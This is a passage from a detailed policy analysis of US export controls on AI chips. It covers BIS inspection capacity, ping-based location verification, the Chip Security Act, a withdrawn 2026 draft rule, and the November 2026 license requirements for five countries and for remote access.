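| 11 (2025) | 1,400 | 140 | 28% | 6% |
| 25 (2026) | 3,180 | 318 | 64% | 13% |
| 65 (requested) | 8,270 | 827 | All, many of them twice | 33% |

The assumptions are rough, and the tenth is a guess. Still, the table suggests that BIS could visit most large sites every year or two if it got the extra officers and counted only a sample of the servers at each site. That workload would be manageable. In the 1990s, by contrast, Commerce expected cheaper computers to make inspections impossible.

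Small buyers are harder to cover. If 500,000 H100s were spread among companies with 200 each, there would be 2,500 companies, and 140 checks would reach fewer than 6 percent of them in a year. Random visits could nevertheless catch a large smuggling ring. If one smuggler controlled ten of those companies and had already emptied all ten, the chance that inspectors would visit at least one of them that year is about 44 percent. A ring with a single shell company would run a risk of only 6 percent. (All of this assumes that BIS has a list of the companies. For sales without a license, it usually has none.)

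### Locating a chip by network delay

In the Diffusion Rule, BIS suggested that companies could check where their chips were by timing replies to a nearby server. CSET calls this method ping-based location verification.

A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key that no other chip has, and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which proves which chip replied, and measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so

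maximum distance in kilometers = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from one of the Malaysian company's GPUs after 4 milliseconds. Light can travel 600 kilometers and back in that time, so the GPU is at most 600 kilometers away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, because light would need more than 17 milliseconds for that round trip. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so the GPU is probably less than 400 kilometers away. Replies to servers in other cities, such as Kuala Lumpur and Bangkok, would narrow the area further.

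The method can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because a busy network also slows a reply. BIS would therefore have to treat a late or missing reply as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of smuggling. A chip in a crate has no power and can't reply, so the method shows little about where a chip is during shipping or storage. It is also less useful near a border. If a server in Hanoi received a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip could be in Vietnam or southern China, and BIS would need a closer server or a faster reply to tell which.

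CSET's September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* compared ping-based verification with physical inspections, video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software, satellite positioning and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. Only ping-based verification and physical inspections met all four of CSET's criteria, which required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and rates of diversion. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification.

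A simulation is weaker evidence than a trial with real smugglers, but such a one-sided result probably doesn't depend on any single assumption. Even so, CSET wrote that location verification has serious shortcomings that advocates have paid too little attention to, and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. It wanted BIS to use the replies as leads for inspectors to follow up.

CSET called the cost "feasible but non-trivial." The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had earlier been more optimistic. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That figure probably leaves out most of the work of investigating suspicious replies, which would fall to the same overstretched agents.

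Researchers are also trying to identify chips without relying on a stored key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel recognized individual GPUs by characteristics of their hardware, with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. A worldwide system would need to be extremely accurate, because if it misidentified one chip in 10,000, checking a million chips would produce 100 false alarms.

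### NVIDIA's objections and its own software

NVIDIA has resisted endorsing a legal requirement. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, the company said they had no "kill switches" (ways to disable a chip remotely) or secret backdoors, and called both bad ideas. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that measuring network delay requires neither. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the main bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the law as requiring a kill switch.

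This answers the technical objection but not the commercial one. A foreign bank or ministry might still dislike owning chips that report to an American server, even if the server can only measure a delay. CSET suggested having a trusted third party certified by BIS run the servers, mainly to avoid conflicts of interest. This arrangement might also reassure some buyers, though probably not those who distrust the US government itself.

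In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." NVIDIA's own engineers may have disagreed. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not answer the magazine's request for comment.

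NVIDIA's later decisions make Foster's account easier to believe. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, it said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) from outside the United States to use the tool. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as verifying the identity and location of NVIDIA products for BIS audits.

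If the requirement had been in force earlier, it might have established what happened to the roughly 50,000 GPUs that NVIDIA could not find at Megaspeed's sites. It would have helped less with Janford Realtor, which never claimed to be a cloud provider. NVIDIA also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money by selling more chips to the same customers it checks. The audits by BIS are therefore important, and BIS needs staff to carry them out.

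### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of verification for advanced chips sold abroad. Its House version dates from May 15, 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the main requirement, while the committee's March 2026 version allows a year.

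That version leaves the choice of method to Commerce. A draft from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists the main options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their own chips
- ping-based location verification
- other mechanisms that the commerce secretary approves

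The act could therefore become law without any chip having to respond to a signal. If Commerce chose audits, their value would depend partly on how much warning the buyer gets. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill specifies "periodic" inspections when it should specify random or very short-notice ones, as in nuclear inspections. This is a good objection, since a buyer who knows the date can arrange to look compliant that day.

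Leaving the choice of method open also has an advantage, because a law that named one method now could commit the government to software that turns out not to work well. CSET wanted BIS to start by letting companies use any method that meets the four criteria, and to decide after a testing period whether to prescribe one.

In June 2026, Michigan congressman Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill (Huizenga 2026). It begins with a study of possible mechanisms and covers chips that someone has illegally "diverted or accessed." The word "accessed" matters because the committee's main requirement is about diversion to "destinations of concern," and a chip that a Chinese firm rents in Malaysia stays in Malaysia.

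In July, Senate sources expected the act to go into the Senate's defense bill too, according to a news report on the *Tech* page (2026) of Senator Jim Banks' office. Congress passes a defense bill nearly every year, so this gave the act a good chance of passing. But the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, complains in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* that this approach has also inhibited debate. In mid-November Congress was still negotiating, and a final text was expected in December.

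### What a cap or an agreement would reveal

If Malaysia had been under the Diffusion Rule's national cap and BIS had licensed the 400 servers, they would have added 3,200 H100s to Malaysia's total, about 6 percent of its allowance. If the company had then sent them all to Shenzhen, the published total would still have included all 3,200, because a cap counts declared sales and the count doesn't change when a server leaves the country.

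License applications give BIS names and addresses for inspectors to visit, an advantage over countries where sellers need no license. BIS needs the applications to count licensed sales against a cap, but a license requirement without a cap would produce the same list. A cap might even make the list less complete if companies that had used up their allowance began buying through small orders or false names.

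An agreement, unlike a cap, could give BIS permission to enter the building where exported chips are supposed to be. Suppose that Malaysia promised to admit American officers within a week of a request. An officer who visited could discover that the racks were empty. But if the only officer in the region had five other countries to cover and didn't come for two years, BIS would know no more than before, even though the terms of the agreement were the same.

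A partner government can also ease the staff shortage. The administration wants 40 more officials overseas, who at the current pace could make about 5,000 checks a year. Eight partner governments with five inspectors each could make as many. Those inspectors would speak the language and could return with a search warrant, but they would be checking companies that their own government may want to protect. The United States could reduce this problem by choosing some of the sites itself and repeating a few of the visits with its own officers.

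An agreement would also make location verification more useful. If chips began failing to respond to location checks, an agreement would let someone visit the site that week. Without one, BIS might have to wait for the host government's permission while the other servers disappeared.

### Registries and data center reports

Missing replies are informative only if officials know where a chip should be. CSET therefore wants one organization, whether BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, to know the intended location of every chip, even after several resales. IAPS also recommended pairing delay measurements with a central registry.

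A registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and intended site. NVIDIA or another designer could make the first entry when the chip leaves the factory, and each seller would add the next owner. With a registry, BIS could have looked up all 3,200 GPUs in the Malaysian order and seen both the distributor in Singapore and the final address, without asking three companies in three countries. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for tracking chips this way instead of searching for hidden data centers, because the chip supply chain is narrow and easier to monitor.

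A registry of exported chips would improve both policies. BIS could apply a country's cap to all chips registered there, including small orders and chips that arrived years ago, rather than only to licensed sales. With an agreement, the partner government could make unregistered resale an offense under its own law. But the entries would still be declarations, so a smuggler could leave a stolen GPU registered in Johor indefinitely unless somebody checked. Chips already abroad would also be missing from the registry at first, and their owners might be slow to register them.

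A registry lists only the chips' owners, so it would not reveal remote access by others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called remote access a "path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot get the chips themselves. Officials need information from the data center's operator to learn about such use.

Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how many hours, because they need this information for billing, Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. He rates monitoring based on these records as possible today. But each company's records cover only its own customers, so a developer who rents equally from five providers appears to each to use a fifth of the chips it really uses. The records also may not show who owns a customer. The November 2026 rule requires exporters to report some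 sales to American-owned sites in five countries, but those reports don't show who rents the chips.

Electricity use is a rough check on what operators declare. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the 400 servers would need around 4 megawatts at full load. If the site's meter showed a tenth of that for months, either the servers were idle or most of them were somewhere else. BIS would need to get this figure from the local utility, perhaps most easily through a partner government. A high reading would be weaker evidence because, as Ansari points out, other heavy computing also uses a lot of power.

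Employees often know what the records leave out. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would create a program at BIS to encourage whistleblowers to report illegal exports (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). If a warehouse holds thousands of fake servers, workers had to unload and label them, and any of those workers could report the fakes without an inspector having to visit.

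## March 2026: a draft rule requiring government assurances for large orders

The Commerce Department came close to replacing the Diffusion Rule in early 2026. On February 26 it sent a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that gathers other departments' comments on new regulations. The draft would have required companies almost anywhere to get American permission to buy AI chips, and large buyers to get assurances from their own governments. Commerce withdrew the draft 15 days later.

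Commerce never published the draft, so its contents are known publicly only from news reports. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described a license requirement for nearly all exports of AI chips and said the rule could still change or never be issued. Alper and Nellis of Reuters saw a document that set conditions by order size. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) reported, citing a source, that the draft was 129 pages long and was the sixth version by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

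### The steps by size

Existing controls required licenses for roughly 40 countries, according to the data center trade publication Capacity's *Washington* (2026). The draft would have extended the requirement to nearly all the others. The requirements for each buyer would have depended on how many chips it wanted. The table compares the Reuters account with Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

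| Number of chips | Alper and Nellis | Tom's Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 | A license, unless the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that prevents larger clusters | A faster approval process |
| Up to 100,000 | Government-to-government assurances | Permission to apply for a license, disclosure of business activities and possible inspections |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials | The same as for 100,000 |
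| 200,000 or more | Investment in US AI data centers or security guarantees, from the buyer's country | Both investment and security assurances |

The accounts disagree about whether Commerce planned to review the smallest orders faster or exempt them from review. A faster review would have given Commerce the buyer's name and address before the chips shipped, while under an exemption it might have learned about a suspicious buyer only through the exporter's monitoring.

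The disagreement over the largest orders matters more, because if a government could choose between investing and giving security guarantees, a rich one could have avoided the guarantees by investing, even for the orders with the most chips. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, agrees with Tom's Hardware that a country would have had to do both.

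It is also unclear whether Commerce meant to count chips or computing power. Reuters refers only to "chips," while the other accounts specify NVIDIA's GB300, and Fudan University adds that chips with equivalent computing power would have counted too. If the draft counted chips, a buyer of 1,001 H100s would have exceeded the smallest step with only 15.8 million total processing performance (TPP), less than the 26.9 million the Diffusion Rule would have allowed without a license. If it counted computing power, the draft was looser than the Diffusion Rule for small buyers of any chip.

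The draft's exemption came with new conditions. An exporter such as NVIDIA or AMD would have had to keep monitoring the chips after delivery, which could have revealed that some had gone missing. Under the Diffusion Rule, a seller's duties on a small order ended soon after delivery.

The software would have stopped the buyer from linking its chips to others in a larger cluster, which could have prevented several small buyers from pooling their chips to train a large model. But according to Alper and Nellis, the buyer only had to agree to use the software, and a smuggler could agree and then remove it, unless the manufacturer had built the restriction into the chip. Chips that can't be linked would also still be useful for running finished models.

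### The steps and the 2025 limits

By total processing performance (TPP), 1,000 GB300s equal about 3,800 H100s. Converted to H100s the same way, the draft rule's other steps were more generous than the Diffusion Rule.

| Step in the draft | TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Compared with the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB300s | 60 million | 3,800 | 2.2 times the review-free threshold |
| 100,000 GB300s | 6 billion | 380,000 | 1.2 times the 2027 limit for one national validated company |
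| 200,000 GB300s | 12 billion | 760,000 | 15 times the national cap, or 7.6 times the doubled cap |

At 8 bits the GB300's advantage is smaller, and 200,000 of them equal 500,000 H100s, or ten times the national cap.

The national cap covered a whole country's licensed imports over three years, whereas the 200,000 threshold would have triggered the strictest conditions for a single buyer. At 130 kilowatts per rack, an installation of that size would need about 360 megawatts, so few projects would have reached it. Commerce had approved 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain. Orders of that size would have fallen well within the range that required government assurances, which Saudi Arabia had already given.

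Nscale, a British company, planned to supply Microsoft with 200,000 GB300s, according to Fudan University. Nscale might have reached the highest step, depending on how Commerce counted the chips across Nscale's sites. According to Tom's Hardware, that step covers chips that one company operates in one country, so Nscale might have avoided it by spreading the chips across several countries.

### What changes when size replaces country

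Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the draft did not favor any group of allies, so Japanese and German companies would have needed permission like all others. This would have closed the gap behind the alleged order of more than 1,000 servers through Japan in the Super Micro case. If each server held eight H100s, the order would have been more than twice the size of the smallest step, and American officials would have reviewed it, though they would still have had to find out who the real buyer was.

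The draft also set no total for any country, as far as the reports show. Suppose ten companies in Malaysia each wanted 90,000 GB300s. Together they would have the equivalent of 3.4 million H100s, 68 times the old national cap, and none would have reached the tier that involved investment. Commerce could have refused any of the orders, but no published limit would have required it to. So the draft lacked the one clear advantage of a cap, which is an upper bound on how many chips can leak out of a country.

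In exchange, the United States would have had more chances to enforce a government's promises. Under the Diffusion Rule, a government could sign once and double its cap. If Malaysia had to give assurances for each large project, American officials could have asked what had happened to the chips from the last one before they approved the next. The promises could also have been more exact, since a government would be vouching for a particular company and building. (If one general agreement could cover every project, much of this advantage would disappear, and the reports don't settle the point.)

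Small orders would have remained the weak point. At eight H100s per server, the Thai order of October 2023 came to about 4,800 H100s, about a quarter above the draft's smallest step. The buyers could have stayed within that step by ordering about 470 servers instead of about 600. Smugglers would have needed about 27 shell companies to match CNAS's median estimate of smuggling in 2024, compared with 60 under the Diffusion Rule.

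The exporter's monitoring might have made up for some of this. But government assurances, like the known safeguards in the Gulf deals, would have covered large data centers and left out the obscure companies that smugglers prefer. Even with this gap, the draft rule would have been stricter than the rules that then applied to Malaysia and Singapore.

### Support and objections

Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the draft rule could help the government deal with diversion to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he thought the license requirements were "overly broad," and that their worldwide reach suggested the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security.

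The investment demand supports his suspicion, because investment does not prevent diversion. Tom's Hardware calculated that if other countries had to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar they spent at home, as the United Arab Emirates had agreed to do, American AI hardware would in effect cost their companies twice as much. This overstates the cost, because an investor in an American data center owns part of it and may earn a profit. But a buyer would still have to raise twice the money, and smaller countries might not be able to.

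Other objections concerned delay and sovereignty. Capacity pointed out that buyers already waited months for chips, and that a license review could add to that. BIS was poorly placed to take on the extra work. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the Washington law firm Miller & Chevalier, found that the bureau had been processing applications more slowly on average since the start of 2025, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

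Capacity also noted that several governments were building their own AI data centers to depend less on foreign technology. Fudan University warned that such sites could become American "enclaves" on foreign soil, with US officials inspecting servers and reading operating logs. Part of this is conjecture about a text that nobody outside government had published. But the conflict is real, because an inspection that reveals a hidden Chinese customer also reveals the honest customers. A government might accept visits more readily if its own inspectors kept the customer records and showed the Americans only the suspicious ones, but the Americans would have to trust it to pick the right ones.

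A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect what President Trump had said about export controls. An industry source called it "diffusion 2.0." Yet Axios reported that Trump regarded chip exports as a bargaining tool and would probably want some control over how much each country received. His advisers may therefore have objected more to writing the terms into a worldwide regulation than to using chips as leverage. Under fixed steps, a government whose companies wanted 150,000 chips could have pointed out that it owed no investment.

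### The withdrawal

OMB was due to return the other departments' comments by March 12. The next day, a notice on its website showed that Commerce had withdrawn the rule. The notice gave no reason (Freifeld, 2026, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*).

A US official told Reuters that the rule "was always a draft" and that all discussions had been preliminary. Another official had earlier called it "a very, very early set of ideas." These descriptions are hard to believe, because the draft was the sixth version and Commerce had submitted it as a final rule, the last stage before publication, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a blog post that follows the government's regulatory notices. A former official told Freifeld, more convincingly, that people in the administration disagreed about how to combine American dominance in AI with national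 security.

Commerce had also promised on March 5 not to return to the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous." People who knew the draft told Freifeld that it seemed quite burdensome too. A worldwide license requirement was hard to reconcile with Commerce's promise.

The withdrawal left the existing license requirements unchanged. Miller & Chevalier noted that in the middle of the year BIS still planned to formally repeal the Diffusion Rule and issue new controls by the end of September. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS took a narrower step in November, when it required licenses for five more countries.

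### The American AI Exports Program

Three days after the withdrawal, Commerce announced that it would accept proposals for the American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales of American AI abroad. A different part of the department, the International Trade Administration, runs the program under an executive order of July 2025. Groups of companies offer "full-stack" packages of chips, data centers, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. US officials present approved packages to foreign buyers, and the sellers may get priority in license reviews and help with financing.

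The security conditions apply mainly to the sellers. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), a group may not include members, subcontractors or local partners that are based in a "country of concern" or majority-owned from one. This legal category includes China. The group must describe its cybersecurity measures and export control compliance program, and identify destinations, uses and users that might raise export control problems. Commerce considers this information when it decides whether a package is in the national interest.

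These conditions would keep a Chinese contractor from installing the servers, but they reveal little about who will use them. A group can apply without a buyer, and if it does not yet know the end user, the call for proposals accepts preliminary information. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) refers to "trusted foreign buyers" without explaining what makes a buyer trusted. The call does not require the buyer's government to promise anything about smuggling, or the data center to report its inventory or customers.

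Approval of a package does not guarantee a license, so officials can still ask about all this if the sale needs one. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* supports the program but calls for rigorous and consistent security rules for exports to keep chips and cloud computing from reaching adversaries. The withdrawn draft was one attempt at such rules.

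Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. Their argument also applies to diversion, because the United States could trade diplomatic support and faster licensing for customs records or inspection rights. It gets nothing in return if it gives that help to sales that were already certain.

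Companies submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the department chose 33 groups, including one led by Salesforce, for what it now called the American SI Exports Program. SI stands for "Super Intelligence," according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). On November 30 the department was due to start taking applications for single deals, which need not include the full stack. Because each of these applications concerns a particular sale, officials have a better chance to ask who the customer is and what its government will do if the chips disappear.

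## November 2026: license requirements for five countries and for rented computing

The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it, and exporters had to work out which parts still applied. In November 2026, BIS issued a document that removed most of the rule. The document also requires licenses for advanced chips going to five more countries, and for data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

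### Did Chinese subsidiaries ever stop needing a license?

Since November 2023, the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies have been subject to what Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* called a worldwide licensing requirement. The Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to another section of the regulations, and BIS stopped enforcing that section in May 2025. A seller could reason that the old section no longer covered these chips and that BIS was not enforcing the new one. If that were right, a Chinese AI company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy any number of H100s without a license.

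The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected this reading in guidance issued on May 31, 2026. It explained that it had suspended only what the Diffusion Rule added, and that the requirement for Chinese-owned buyers predated the rule. BIS probably meant this all along, since none of its reasons for repealing the rule involved selling more chips to Chinese companies. But it took a year to put this in writing, and a seller accused of a violation during that year could fairly cite the confusing text in its defense.

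Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have bought NVIDIA's Blackwell chips without licenses during an 18-month enforcement gap, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap. The 18-month figure is too high, because only a little over a year passed between the two announcements. Apart from that, the article and the officials could both be right, since the license requirement may have applied throughout while some sellers ignored it. The guidance gives no figure for how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in that time.

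"Until further notice," the guidance also did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using, storing or servicing their chips. A Chinese-owned data center that had bought chips during the confusion could probably keep running them.

### Five more countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its new rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so BIS was apparently not the rule's main author.

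Sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also restores the license requirements for the country groups that BIS covered before the Diffusion Rule.

The change affects small buyers most. Morrison Foerster names only one license exception that survived the repeal, for chips in manufacturing, so the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders is apparently gone. A trading company in Kuala Lumpur that wants fifty servers, or a university that wants one, now has to appear in a license application before the order ships. Even the draft that Commerce withdrew in March would have treated orders of up to about 1,000 chips more leniently.

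BIS also gave sellers only three days, plus 30 days' grace for some shipments already on their way. That left little time for a rush of shipments like the one alleged in the Super Micro case, which came shortly before the Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. Vargas (2026), in *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil*, reported on November 17 that the effective date was still unconfirmed.

Under the five-country requirement, a seller needs no license if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but the seller must meet reporting requirements. Google, unlike NVIDIA's Malaysian partner YTL, can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without waiting for BIS.

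This makes sense for large cloud companies, which have a lot to lose if they break American law. But Hao Global and Janford Realtor, the companies in two of the smuggling cases, were American. A smuggler could register a company in Delaware, order servers for a supposed data center in Malaysia, and perhaps avoid needing a license. BIS would then have to spot the problem in the seller's report. Morrison Foerster refers to "qualifying" American buyers, so the conditions may exclude some shell companies.

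### No national caps

The national caps of 790 million TPP disappeared with the rest of the Diffusion Rule's tier system. Morrison Foerster's list of changes contains no new limit on how much a country may import, so BIS can license as many chips for Malaysia as it wants. If BIS officials approve too many suspicious orders, no national cap limits how many chips can be diverted.

The strictness of the new requirement depends on how BIS reviews applications. Its summary of the rule doesn't give a review policy for chips sent to the five countries. If BIS presumes approval, as it did for most countries in 2023, officials will need a reason to refuse a buyer. Under case-by-case review, a buyer with an unclear business plan would find it harder to get a license. The choice may matter more to honest companies than to smugglers, because a smuggler with convincing false documents could pass either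 review.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary also doesn't mention assurances from the buyer's government or a procedure for taking a country off the list. According to the summary, the commerce secretary can add a country after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) describes the rule as giving Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers will face more safeguards.

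Under the Diffusion Rule, governments at least knew in advance that an agreement might double their cap. Malaysia's government now has to negotiate to find out what it would get in return for a promise. The July 2026 exemption for approved companies in the United Arab Emirates suggests that it could get a great deal, though military cooperation was a major reason for that decision.

The license requirement gives the United States more to bargain with. American negotiators can now offer Malaysia faster approvals, or an exemption for companies that pass regular inspections. Either benefit would reward measures against diversion, as long as negotiators didn't trade it for something else.

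### The limit on rented computing

BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology over the internet, a power many people thought it lacked.

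The November rule takes a less direct approach by controlling the chips. A seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. Under US export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that this is highly probable, so sellers can't protect themselves by refusing to ask. Sellers and data centers must also check who owns or controls their customers.

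The control can apply years after the sale. If a Malaysian data center buys chips to serve local banks and later rents enough of them to a Chinese developer, the data center's owner or operator must get a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original purchase. The usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts doesn't apply either.

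Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s or 200 GB300 GPUs, and the GB300s would fill fewer than three racks. DeepSeek trained its well-known model on just over 2,000 GPUs, so a developer could not rent a cluster of that size from one data center without a license.

To see what 760 H100s could do, suppose that a Chinese company rents them for a full year and trains a model at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed. Each H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the total is

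760 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31.5 × 10⁶ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

The limit is about a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations that the Diffusion Rule used to define the most advanced models. A company below the limit could still train a useful smaller model, or run a finished one for many users. Above the limit, the license requirement covers both training and running models, whereas the Diffusion Rule let validated companies rent out chips for running finished models.

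It isn't entirely clear whether BIS will apply the limit to each customer separately or to all of them combined. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the limit as computing power provided to "an entity," while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies." Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same data center. Together they use nearly 16 million TPP, which is over the limit, but each uses only about 1.6 million. If BIS adds them together, a large data center might need a license to serve many small Chinese businesses.

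BIS adds up computing power across "linked" data centers, which share work and data as if they were one site. A developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers without any provider exceeding the limit. The developer would struggle to train one large model across all five, but could easily run trained models on the 3,500 chips.

The control apparently does not cover data centers in the United States. It restricts exports and transfers abroad, and moving a chip from a warehouse in Texas to a data center in Virginia is neither. A Chinese company could therefore try to rent American chips in U.S. data centers. The Remote Access Security Act might address this if it became law, because it would cover foreign users' access to chips rather than the movement of chips.

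### Shopping recommendations and existing customers

The limit does not apply to "commercial recommender systems," which choose the products or videos that a website shows each user. BIS argued that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

This exemption will be hard to check. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, needs a lot of computing power for recommendations, and it also develops large AI models. The same GPUs can do both. A data center's operator would have to know what ByteDance was running as well as who the customer was, and many cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' work. The operator could require ByteDance to use separate chips for recommendations, but it would still need a way to tell whether ByteDance complied.

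Data centers that were already above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue the service. Applying by that date is not enough. BIS can take 90 days to process an application, so an operator could apply on the first day and still miss the deadline.

The penalty for missing it is also unusual. Operators will "face future export restrictions," which would matter much less to a company that already has all the chips it wants than to one that needs more every year. BIS may have chosen this penalty because operators could argue that they had relied on its earlier position on renting.

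### One Malaysian order under both rules

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 400 servers containing a total of 3,200 H100s, or about 51 million TPP. The table compares what would have happened under the Diffusion Rule, if BIS had enforced it, with what happens under the November 2026 rule. It also covers a few variations of the order.

| Order | Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
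| 3,200 H100s for the Malaysian company | License, using about 6 percent of Malaysia's cap | License, with no national cap |
| The same order after others have used up the cap | Policy of denial | The same review as any other order |
| 1,600 H100s for the Malaysian company | No license | License |
| 3,200 H100s for a large American cloud company in Malaysia | No license if BIS had validated the company, which could keep at most 7 percent of its computing power in Malaysia | No license and no such limit, but the seller must report |
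| The Malaysian company rents 1,000 of its H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Allowed, unless BIS forbade it in the license | A license for remote access, reviewed case by case |

The November rule is stricter on the two kinds of diversion that smugglers and Chinese developers seem to prefer, because officials must review the smaller order and the rental requires permission. The Malaysian company can still rent up to about 760 of its 3,200 chips, a little under a quarter, to Chinese customers without BIS's permission.

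The Diffusion Rule would have been stricter only once the cap was full, when BIS would have refused the company whether or not it was honest. If Malaysia had signed an agreement that doubled the cap, the order would have used about 3 percent of the larger cap, and BIS would have been less likely to refuse the company. Under the November rule, an agreement would change how the order is treated only if BIS decided that it should.

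Under either rule, BIS would still have to send someone to check whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia. The Malaysian authorities could get there faster, but only if they knew where to look.

### Threats to governments that tolerate evasion

BIS announced that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule. It might respond with:

- restrictions on imports from the country
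- new license requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign people and companies involved

BIS's summary does not define "tolerate." If Malaysia prosecuted ten smugglers while another country looked for none, an official in Washington might conclude from the headlines that Malaysia had more smuggling. That would discourage governments from looking for smugglers. An agreement could avoid this by setting exact duties, such as admitting an inspector within a week, and by promising not to punish a government for smuggling it reports.

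The fourth threat is the most believable. In November the United States put the cloud company Megaspeed and six affiliated companies on its trade blacklist, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). These penalties fall on the companies officials suspect and cost American businesses relatively little.

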